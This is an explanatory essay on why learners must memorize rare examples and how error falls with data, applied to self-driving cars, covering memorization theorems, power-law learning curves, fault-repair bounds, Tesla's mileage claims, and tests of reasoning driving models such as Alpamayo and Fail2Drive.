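Feldman's theorem concerns only labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020), which Feldman co-wrote, proves that in some problems a nearly optimal learner has to store almost everything about many of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, the examples are strings of bits. Each kind of string fixes some of the bits, and the rest are coin flips. Suppose, for illustration, that a string has 10,000 bits and its kind fixes 400 of them. A second string of that kind will match the first on those 400 and on about half of the other 9,600, or about 5,200 in all. A string of a different kind will match on about 5,000, give or take 50, so a learner that has kept the whole first string can easily tell the two apart. Having seen only one string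 of the kind, the learner doesn't know which 400 bits to keep. If it saved space by keeping a random tenth of the bits, it would get about 520 matches for the same kind and about 500 for a different kind, give or take 16, and would often be wrong.

More examples solve this problem, because a bit that differs between two members of a kind can't be one of the fixed ones. After five examples, about 600 of the irrelevant bits still look fixed, but after ten, only about 19 do.

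Brown and colleagues measure memorization as how much an observer who already knew the true rule for every kind could still learn about the training data by inspecting the trained model. For any learner close to the best possible, this is a constant fraction of the information in the entire dataset. They also trained classifiers on artificial data like this and reconstructed singletons from the classifiers' answers alone.

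Their proofs assume that the kinds are independent, which they admit is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the amount of irrelevant information a learner must store falls when it has more than one example of a kind. If an example consists of d numbers and the task is to tell a cluster of such examples from random background, the amount falls roughly as d/k, where k is the number of examples from the cluster, so a learner with ten examples must store about a tenth as much as a learner with one. In the problem with the fixed bits, the amount falls exponentially as examples are added. For the cluster problem, they prove that more data is the only way to reduce memorization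 without losing accuracy. In a dataset with many kinds, the kinds with the fewest examples add the most to the total amount a learner must store.

### Who loses when a system memorizes less

Engineers sometimes limit memorization on purpose through differential privacy, a family of training methods that restrict how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Compression, which shrinks a model to save memory or computing time, can have a similar effect. Feldman's theorem implies that both should reduce accuracy on long-tailed data, most of all for rare groups.

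His example has ten labels and 5,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, and no memorization score may exceed 0.5. A group with 50,000 examples loses about 1.5 points of accuracy, on top of an optimal error of 1.8%. A group with the same number of kinds but 10,000 examples loses about 3.5 points, on top of 11.3%. In a dataset containing both groups, the average loss is only about 1.8 points, which hides the smaller group's loss, more than twice that of the larger group. The number of kinds also matters, since a group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 kinds loses about 3.1 points.

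Feldman cites experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which differentially private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. He expects better methods to close some but not all of this gap. He also cites Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who found that differential privacy reduces accuracy unequally, and Hooker and colleagues, who found the same for compression. In both cases, the extra errors were concentrated on unusual examples.

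*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a network trained on a version of ImageNet with few examples of some classes. The network was trained with and without a penalty that stops memorization. With the penalty, it failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training examples, while accuracy on the larger classes sometimes improved. Driving software compressed to fit a car's computer could in principle lose what it learned from its rarest examples in the same way, though this experiment tested a training penalty on an image classifier, not compression.

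Feldman suggests restricting memorization less for the groups that would otherwise lose the most. This seems reasonable for compression, but for privacy it gives the smallest groups the weakest protection. Brown and colleagues point out that the examples a learner most needs to memorize are unique records from small groups, which are also the most likely to be sensitive.

### When memorizing is harmful, and when it goes further

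Whether memorization helps depends partly on how noisy the data are. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) study a linear model with more parameters than data points. They find conditions under which the best learner must fit its training data much more closely than the noise seems to justify, and others under which doing so is harmful. The noise level at which memorization switches between helpful and harmful depends on what the learner can assume in advance. Their result fits with Feldman's condition that a singleton's label must be more likely to be correct than any other label.

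Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize existing theory for lumping valid but unusual examples together with errors. The criticism is fair for real data. In Feldman's model a learner can use only counts, but a real learner may have other clues, such as whether separately trained networks agree about an example. If such clues are reliable, a learner could memorize the unusual examples and discard many of the errors.

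Memorizing an example may also help a model with other kinds of examples. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, consider a linear model in which each example combines a few features and the right answer is the sum of their separate contributions. They prove that a learner can often work out a feature's contribution from a single appearance. It can then predict the answer for combinations of rare features it has never seen together. For a combination of t such features, the expected squared error is at most about t times the variance of the noise in the labels.

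They also tested this with neural networks trained to add three handwritten digits. In the training data, 9 was the rarest digit, and every test case included at least one 9, mostly in combinations the networks had never seen. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while one that took in all three at once did much worse. In another experiment, they added characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks of the first type could solve sums containing two of these characters, but only if they had memorized the training data.

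This affects Koopman's argument about combinations, because if the clues in a street scene simply added up, a car could handle a trillion combinations of forty clues by learning only forty contributions. The clues around a stop sign don't seem to add up this way. A hand on the pole changes what the car should do if the pole is loose but not if it is bolted to the pavement, so the car has to learn how the clues interact. The digit experiment also worked only because the network's design matched the structure of the task, and nobody knows in advance how to divide a street scene so neatly.

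### The error that remains

Feldman's theorem quantifies the extra error a learner makes by failing to memorize, compared with the best possible learner. A learner that fits all of its examples and guesses sensibly about the rest makes no extra error, so the theorem doesn't imply that rare failures must persist. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) connects the theorem to limits on language models' accuracy that also depend on singletons, but those limits concern facts for which the model has too little evidence.

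In the Zipf example, the best learner's 15% error comes entirely from kinds it has never seen. In terms of the identity for residual error, M is 17% and the failure rate is 90% on new kinds and zero on familiar ones. The 90% comes from Feldman's assumption that each unseen label is a pure guess among ten, which he makes because he is studying problems where a learner can't predict a kind's label well without seeing an example. If a learner could use what it knew about similar kinds to get nine out of ten unseen kinds right, its error would be 1.7%, with the same data and the same missing mass. It would also need to memorize less, since it could predict many of the singletons' labels from the other examples.

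More data would also lower the error, even if unseen kinds stayed completely unpredictable. With the same 50,000 kinds and ten times as many examples, the best learner's error falls from about 15% to about 2%. With a hundred times as many, it falls to about one in 800,000, because even the rarest kind has appeared about nine times on average. The best learner's error therefore goes to zero as data accumulate, as long as the number of kinds is finite and neither the kinds nor their frequencies change.

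## The view that error keeps falling with experience

A learner's error can approach zero even if there are infinitely many kinds of situation, provided that the kinds and their frequencies stay the same and the learner handles every kind it has met. If the target for the missing mass (the total probability of the kinds not yet met) is 1%, some finite group of the most common kinds covers at least 99.5% of cases, because the probabilities of all the kinds add up to 1. The other kinds contribute at most 0.5% to the missing mass, even if none of them has ever turned up. Each kind in the common group has a fixed probability, so its chance of staying absent shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate, and eventually the group contributes less than 0.5% too. The same argument works for any target above zero.

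Even if error keeps falling with experience, it may fall very slowly. If there were a trillion equally rare kinds of situation, then after a billion cases there would still be a 99.9% chance that the next one was of a kind not seen before. To predict that error will fall, we only have to assume that the world stays the same, but to predict when, we also have to know how probability is distributed among the rare kinds.

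### How fast the missing mass falls

Suppose the i-th most common kind has frequency C/iᵃ, where a is above 1 and C is whatever constant makes the frequencies add up to 1. After n cases, kinds with a frequency well above 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and kinds with a frequency well below 1/n mostly haven't. The boundary is where C/iᵃ = 1/n, which is at rank i = (Cn)^(1/a). The kinds beyond rank i have a total frequency of about C × i^(1−a)/(a − 1). Putting the boundary rank into this expression gives

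M ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

If a = 2, the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the missing mass to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The missing mass falls from 2.2% after 1,000 cases to 0.22% after 100,000. If a = 1.25, the exponent is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much data. The missing mass then falls from about 27% after 1,000 cases to 2.7% only after 100 million.

New kinds of case never run out in this world, but they become rarer. With a = 2, a system meets about 1,380 kinds in its first million cases and about 570 more in its second million, or about one new kind in every 1,750 cases.

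Hutter (2021) derived this rate in *Learning Curve Theory*, writing the exponent equivalently as α/(1 + α), where α = a − 1. He wanted to explain why the error of neural networks tends to fall as n^(−β), where n is the amount of training data and β is usually below 1/2. Error typically falls faster, as 1/√n or 1/n, in models with a fixed number of quantities to estimate. Hutter therefore conjectured that any explanation of the slower curves must involve data of unbounded complexity.

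His learner is about as simple as a learner can be. It stores every labeled example, repeats the stored label when the same item comes up again, and counts as wrong on every new item. Its expected error is therefore exactly the missing mass. Hutter worked out the curve for several kinds of tail:

| Frequencies of the kinds | How the error falls | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
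| m equally common kinds | e^(−n/m) | 2.3m more cases |
| Infinite list, frequencies fall exponentially | 1/n | 10 times as much |
| Infinite list, proportional to 1/i² | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| Infinite list, proportional to 1/i^1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |

With an infinite list, the error never stays below the order of 1/n permanently, however steeply the frequencies fall, but with a finite list it eventually does. Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. His learner's error on these words followed a power law reasonably well at first, then fell faster because the sample contained a limited number of distinct words.

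If the labels are noisy, the error cannot fall below the level of the noise. A pedestrian standing at the curb is a familiar situation, but no amount of data will settle whether that person will step off, although a car can slow down in either case.

Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures at least one true reason for the curves. Its biggest omission is generalization. His analysis would nearly apply to a learner that generalizes if someone could sort similar cases into fixed groups in advance, but he thinks it more plausible that the right groups depend on how much data the learner has. An experienced driving system might treat situations as one kind that a less experienced system treats as ten, and its error would then fall faster than the formula implies.

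### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, get the same exponent from a different starting point. They suppose that a network learns in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding numbers, and the network either has it or doesn't. The frequencies with which the quanta are needed for prediction follow a power law, and the network needs a threshold number of examples, τ, to learn each one.

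With D examples, the network acquires every quantum that appears at least τ times, or those with a frequency above τ/D. This is Hutter's calculation with n replaced by D/τ. If a system needs 100 examples of each kind instead of one, it needs 100 times as much data to reach any given error, but each further tenfold cut in error still multiplies the data required by the same factor.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd number. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

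They then looked at Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the word or word fragment that came next. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit the trend. According to the theory, the exponent for data should be 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077. At that rate, cutting the loss to a tenth would take about ten trillion times as much data.

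Average loss is a poor guide to how often a model fails. Most of the predictions had a loss close to zero, and the share of such predictions grew with model size. The average came mainly from a minority with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right continuation a probability between one in 32 and one in 1,000. A model can therefore master many more situations while its average loss barely changes.

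The theory fitted the language models less well than the artificial tasks. On most word fragments, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes, whereas the simple version of the theory predicts a sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these fragments draws on several quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because enough small steps can add up to almost any smooth curve.

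### What later work found

Some later work supports the link between long tails and power-law learning. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, shows that the power law for language models follows from Zipf's law for words under broad assumptions. The first step of his derivation is Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text, much as the count of kinds grew from 1,380 to 1,950 above. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) takes a similar view of learning in general, associating exponential curves with uniform environments and power-law curves with environments that have a heavy tail of rare situations. This agrees with the first and last rows of Hutter's table.

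Other results suggest that the tail is only part of the explanation. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial data from nested rules, some much rarer than others, as a grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. When networks learned to classify the data, their error hardly fell during a long initial phase, then fell with Hutter's exponent. With 25 rules per symbol, each extra level of nesting made the initial phase 25 times as long. An engineer who saw only this phase could easily conclude that more data didn't help.

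When the networks had to predict the next symbol instead, the exponent depended on the nesting, and the frequencies of the rules affected only the details of the curve. Language models are trained on this type of task.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went on to predict the exponent for real text without fitting anything to the learning curve. Their theory concerns how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two words weakens with the distance between them, roughly as distance^(−β). In a sample of P words, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as distance^(−γ). Combining the two gives

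avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The prediction closely matched the curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. In this theory, which does not include a list of rare kinds, more data helps mainly by letting the model use more context. The same paper cites work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law curves in artificial data that had no explicit power law.

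A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a system faces a long tail of kinds, and its slope may be a poor guide to the tail's shape. Engineers who want to estimate how much of the world a robotaxi has yet to encounter would do better to count singletons, the kinds of situation that appear only once in their logs. The competing theories agree that error keeps falling as data accumulate, at least until only the unpredictability in the data remains.

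### A guarantee for any finite number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound applies to find-and-fix whatever the shape of the tail. It puts the failure rate after t miles at no more than N/(et), where N is the number of kinds of failure. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds and a starting rate of one surprise per million miles, the bound guarantees an improvement only after about 37 billion miles.

Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the bound is a worst case, because a system can reach it only if all its faults are equally common, as in Koopman's example. If the faults' frequencies are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the actual failure rate is about a quarter of the bound.

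The bound assumes that the system's use doesn't change, that repairing one fault doesn't alter how often the others cause failures, and that engineers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. If engineers need to see a fault d times before they can repair it, the bound rises to Nd/(et). With d = 10, Koopman's 37 billion miles become 370 billion.

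Bad repairs do limited lasting damage. A fault introduced by a repair can contribute at most 1/(e × the mileage since that repair) to the failure rate, so in time it becomes no worse than the fault it replaced. This assumes that each repair introduces at most one new fault, and that repairing the new fault doesn't introduce another.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with the records of several real systems, including the software of a telephone exchange called Tropico-R. The software's failure rate fell from roughly one failure a day to roughly one a year, and a refined version of the bound tracked the decline to within a factor of three. They had to guess the total number of faults, and used one and a half times the number already found, so this was an easier test than a forecast made in advance. Earlier research had suggested that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, which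 is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield later used this assumption to derive a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

### The march of nines

Engineers who have worked on self-driving cars tend to measure progress in nines, where 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that "it's a march of nines" and that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy thought the technology was very close after a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, but a car that fails on one ride in ten would still give nine out of ten visitors a perfect ride.

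He thought his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years, though he wasn't sure of the number, and said more remained.

If every nine takes the same amount of work, the error falls exponentially with work. In Hutter's table, the error falls exponentially with data only in the first row. In the other rows, each nine takes 10, 100 or 100,000 times as much data as the system has already had. But Karpathy was talking about work, which can also go into collecting data faster or learning more from each example. If a company's total data doubled every year, each nine would take a constant 6.6 years with a = 2, and 16.6 years with a = 1.25. Gaining two or three nines in five years would have taken 10,000 to a million times as much data with a = 2, so much of the improvement presumably came from better methods.

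The number of nines also depends on the unit. Koopman's target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles is eight nines if you count miles, but seven if you count ten-mile trips. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, says in Tech Brew that carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. He doesn't give the unit either, and his company sells the kind of data that would help close the gap. Still, 99.997% allows only about a thirtieth as many failures as 99.9%. Closing that gap with data alone would take about 1,100 times as much data if a = 2, and about 41 million times as much if a = 1.25.

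### Ten billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post and explains that Musk was responding to the chipmaker Nvidia's move into self-driving. Tesla's fans had been arguing that Nvidia was far behind on real-world training, so a high mileage requirement suited Tesla.

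Musk had also raised the requirement. Electrek recalls that his earlier figure was 6 billion miles, and by the end of September 2025 Tesla had logged nearly that many with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver has to supervise. When the count passed 10.03 billion in 2026, Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still didn't appear to be close. Passing 10 billion miles made no obvious difference, though this doesn't strictly refute Musk, because miles driven with FSD are not the same as miles of training data.

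The theory gives little reason to expect a sharp improvement at 10 billion miles. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles lowers the missing mass by about 23% if a = 2 and by about 10% if a = 1.25, and the curve has no step at 10 billion or anywhere else. A mileage target makes sense only with a tolerable failure rate and a measured slope, and Musk's statement includes neither. Electrek's writer also doubted, without using the mathematics, that any "magical mileage milestone" unlocks autonomy.

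Tesla's mileage weakens one part of Koopman's argument. A billion miles is an enormous test for a company that has to do the driving itself, but Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD engaged, according to Carscoops. At that rate, they cover a billion miles in about five weeks and would cover 37 billion in about three and a half years. Improvement in Koopman's second example would still be slow, but it would take years instead of centuries.

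Engineers have to notice the failures as well as accumulate the miles. A supervising driver may brake before the car does anything a computer would flag as a mistake. Most of the other miles contain nothing new. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its cars collect is useful. Tech Brew reports that Motional built a system to search for the useful data automatically.

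Searching in this way can make error fall faster than the power law predicts. Hutter's formula assumes that a system learns from cases as they come, so most of its data soon consists of kinds it already handles. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, who improved on power-law scaling, in theory and in practice, by choosing the training data carefully. If a system needs 100 examples of each kind, a company still has to wait for the first one or think of it in advance, but if it can find the other 99 in its archive, it doesn't have to wait for them to happen again.

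### When the world keeps changing

All of these results assume a fixed world, and drift breaks that assumption. Koopman (2025) applied this objection to inferring a car's safety from the miles it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, he wrote that every software update, which he suggested might be weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience", as does every change in the environment where the car operates.

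Some changes do little harm in the long run. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a system with several modes of use, each with its own faults. The failure rate jumps whenever the system enters a new mode, then falls as engineers find the faults there. Once the system has been through every mode, the original bound applies as if there had been only one. The telephone exchanges behaved somewhat like this. They had more failures after extensive use, apparently because new installations triggered faults that the old ones hadn't. Similarly, a robotaxi that has driven through a few winters should have encountered most winter conditions.

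A world that keeps producing new kinds of failure is harder to deal with, but simple counting still gives a limit. Suppose that each kind causes one failure and that engineers then repair it for good. The total number of failures over T miles can't be more than the N kinds that existed at the start plus the kinds that have appeared since. Dividing by T gives

average failure rate ≤ N/T + (new kinds per mile)

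The first term goes to zero as the miles accumulate, but the second remains. With drift, the failure rate therefore approaches a floor instead of zero. This floor is at most the rate at which the world and the company's own updates create new kinds of failure. If each kind takes d failures to repair, the floor is up to d times as high.

The floor depends on how much the fleet drives. Suppose, for illustration, that changes in the world create 1,000 new kinds of failure a year, however many robotaxis are on the road, since new road layouts and types of scooter don't arrive faster when the fleet grows. In the long run, a fleet that drives a billion miles a year would have at most about one such failure per million miles, and a fleet that drives ten billion would have at most about one per ten million. The larger fleet could still have the same 1,000 failures a year, so the public might see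 no improvement even though each ride was ten times safer.

This advantage disappears if the fleet grows by moving into new places. If each new city brings its own kinds of failure, the number of new kinds per mile may stay constant however large the fleet becomes. The same is true if a company changes its software more often as it grows. To lower the floor, the company would have to fix more than one kind of failure at a time, or have cars that can handle a new kind the first time they encounter it.

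## The view that a capable system can handle what it has not seen

The number of kinds of situation a car has not seen overstates the danger if the car can handle most of them the first time they occur. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A system that could reason would infer that a child might be chasing the ball and slow down before any child came into view.

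In the identity for residual error, this ability lowers the failure rate on new kinds but leaves M, the missing mass, unchanged. Feldman's 15% error assumes a learner without this ability, which can only guess about kinds it has never seen. The ability would also help with drift. If a car handled nine out of ten new kinds correctly from the start, its minimum failure rate would be a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

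The claim is hard to test because what counts as a new kind of situation depends on how far learning carries over. If a car handles a strange situation using what it learned elsewhere, a critic can reply that the situation wasn't really new. A fair test therefore requires listing the new kinds of situation before the car drives.

### Writing out the reasoning first

Many learned driving models imitate people by training on recorded drives and learning to produce the path the human driver took. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes such models as brittle in the long tail, where examples are sparse and the models have a limited grasp of cause and effect. Nvidia's remedy is a model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path.

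According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the model takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, text commands, and the car's recent positions and rotations. It produces an explanation in words and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The explanation might be that the right side of the lane is closed ahead, so the car should slow down and steer slightly left.

The hope is that a system that can describe a scene in words will be able to apply what it knows to scenes that look unfamiliar. A car that has never encountered a sofa on a highway may still recognize it as a large object in its lane, which it has practice handling. A language model has also learned from a huge amount of material unrelated to driving, including some about sofas. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports Nvidia's claim at the CES trade show in January 2026 that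 edge cases require models that can reason about cause and effect, "especially when situations fall outside a model's training experience".

Nvidia's figures don't establish that a capable system can handle what it has not seen. Nvidia tested a later and larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoner with a 2-billion-parameter path planner. On 1,434 difficult samples, its average error over 6.4 seconds was 0.911 meters. This measure is generous because the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the human driver's counts. A car on the road has to pick one path without knowing what the human driver would have done. The samples also come from Nvidia's own driving data, and a difficult sample need not involve a new kind of situation.

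Reasoning also takes time. Controls must respond within milliseconds, and Yu and colleagues describe the conflict between this requirement and slow deliberation as unresolved. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is adding a slower layer for understanding context above the one that makes fast, safety-critical decisions.

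### Whether the car follows its reasoning

Written reasoning can help only if it affects the driving. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They used KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 unusual scenes that they recorded over two years, including accidents, road closures, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. They ran ten models, some built for driving and others general-purpose, such as GPT-5.6 Luna. A small text classifier picked out the four steering and acceleration actions described in each model's reasoning, and the researchers compared them with the path the model planned.

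All four actions matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. The measure is strict, since a single mismatch fails the scene. OneVL, a driving model, matched on 77% of individual actions but on all four in only 39% of scenes.

Wagner and colleagues then asked which was better when a model's plan in words disagreed with the path it chose. They scored paths from 0, for a crash, to 10, for driving like an expert. For eight of the ten models, the plan in words usually scored higher than the chosen path, and turning the words into a path with a simple model of the car's motion raised the average score.

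Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 were the exceptions, and they also drove best of the ten. Their written plans won only 46% and 38% of the disagreements, respectively. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path, Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10. The paths stayed mostly sensible even when the researchers scrambled the reasoning into nonsense.

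This complicates another of their findings, that reasoning models generalize better. Three of the four driving models that reason scored between 3.9 and 5.1, while three older models that don't scored between 2.7 and 3.5. (The fourth reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.1, below two of the older ones.) But the Alpamayo models kept their lead with the reasoning hidden, so the lead must have another source. They may have been trained on more or better data, or training on explanations may have improved their driving even when the explanations are hidden. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because the models differ in too many ways.

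A car can act safely even when its explanation doesn't match its actions, just as people often brake first and work out why afterwards. But the mismatch means a developer can't use the explanation as evidence that the car understood a strange scene. The scores are also modest. No model averaged much above 5, and a 4 means a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction. The test doesn't simulate how other road users would react, so it measures the first few seconds of an interaction better than a long one.

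### Rare events made to order

Developers can also simulate rare events and train on them before they happen. Waymo (2026) described a simulator called the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. A simulation can start with a real event from the road and continue with generated images and readings. Waymo claims that the simulator can produce events its cars would almost never record, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, because Genie 3 brings in knowledge from outside Waymo's own driving.

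Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) notes that Genie 3 builds its worlds from text prompts. Koopman's objection to simulation therefore still applies, because somebody has to think of the event first. Google DeepMind said in a post, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Waymo Catches World Model Fever*, that the simulator helps cars with "rare, unpredictable events before encountering them in reality". But an event that an engineer thought to request, such as an encounter with an elephant, was not entirely unpredictable.

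A generative model may add details that nobody asked for, so it is less limited than a simulator in which engineers place every object by hand, but it still tends to produce the scene in the prompt. Simulated practice mostly lowers M in the identity. If a car has practiced with simulated elephants that were realistic enough, a real elephant is no longer a new kind of situation for it. Practice with many strange animals might also teach a car to be careful around animals in general, but checking this would require testing it with animals left out of the training.

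Mobileye starts from failures instead of prompts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that simply adding data is much too slow. (Shashua is Mobileye's chief executive.) They start from the same kind of tail as Hutter, with frequencies proportional to 1/i^β, and add uncertainty about the right action, since a recording shows only one of several good ways to drive. They find that

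error ∝ n^(−(β − 1)/(2β))

This exponent is half Hutter's. With β = 1.25, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten billion times as much data, compared with 100,000 times in Hutter's model. Cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

Their alternative is a tool called Meteor, which looks for patterns in failures using a model that can interpret images and language. Suppose a car's software misses several pedestrians. Meteor might generate the hypothesis that the software relies on a head, torso and legs being visible together. It then searches millions of hours of driving for related scenes, with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "draped clothing person", and runs the software on the results. If the software does significantly worse than usual on these scenes, Meteor counts the hypothesis as confirmed and sends examples for training.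 Where real examples are scarce, a second tool called Genario generates more and varies the light, the weather and the position of obstacles.

The training objective changes accordingly. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a failure to notice a fallen motorcyclist hardly counts, because fallen motorcyclists are so rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead want to solve

min over θ of [ max over s of (average loss on variations of s) ]

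where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and s for a scenario that Meteor can describe in words. Training then works on the worst scenario, however rare it is. Averaging over its variations keeps one mislabeled picture from dominating.

This approach still relies on finding and fixing failures, but each fix is meant to prevent many more of them, as in the version of Koopman's example where fixing one member of a group fixes the other 999. Neither of Mobileye's two accounts reports how much the failure rate fell, so the size of the groups is unknown.

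Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), published the same day, is more careful, and explains that Meteor doesn't target "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable. A car would most need to cope without preparation in these events, and Meteor doesn't help with them.

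### Matched ordinary and strange routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) specifies in advance which kinds of situation count as new. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a simulator that driving researchers commonly use. The two routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes something about it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changed routes cover 17 new classes of situation, and the rules forbid training on them.

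On average, seven learned driving models succeeded on 63% of the ordinary routes and 48% of the changed ones. The four strongest models' failure rate roughly doubled, from 22% to 42%. The effect depended heavily on what had changed. The scores below combine the success rate with a driving score.

| What the changed route tests | Example | Average change in score, four strongest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
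| A rarely practiced behavior | Trucks block the whole road | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | A parked car at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | A construction cone in another lane | Slight drop |

In the hardest scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. One of them, SimLingo, planned its path along the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle there. It recognized everything except the wall, which shows how a new combination can mislead a system that can handle each part separately. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although its lidar should have made the picture irrelevant.

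Perception errors don't explain most of this. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. It had apparently learned how to respond to traffic cones without learning their purpose. At construction sites, its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. When they put a mailbox on the center line, where it blocked nothing, PlanT swerved around it as if it were a cone at a construction site.

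Broad prior training didn't solve the problem either. The success rate of SimLingo, which is built on a model that learned from pictures and text, fell from 79% to 55%. When a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, it collided in 87% of cases, often while describing a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

Some of what the models had learned did apply to unfamiliar situations. Two of the models were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, apparently because long, upright legs made deer and zebras look like pedestrians. Stickers and snow on stop signs did not affect three of the four models. The fourth still recognized the signs but sometimes stopped too far back.

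CARLA is only partly realistic, and models trained in it see the same small set of objects repeatedly. A company with millions of hours of real driving might do better, so these numbers are stronger evidence of the weakness of imitation than of how any robotaxi on the road performs.

### Adding a language model when the driver gets stuck

*AUTOAGENTO* (2026) reports much better results on the same routes. The developers added a supervisor to existing driving models without changing the models themselves. A rule-based checker examines each planned path for collisions and other problems. If it rejects all of them, a language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, chooses a maneuver such as braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle or reversing. The language model can revise this plan if the checker finds a problem with it.

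With the supervisor, a driving model called SparseDriveV2 went from 53% to 81% success on the changed routes. BridgeDrive, the strongest model without the supervisor, went from 75% to 85%.

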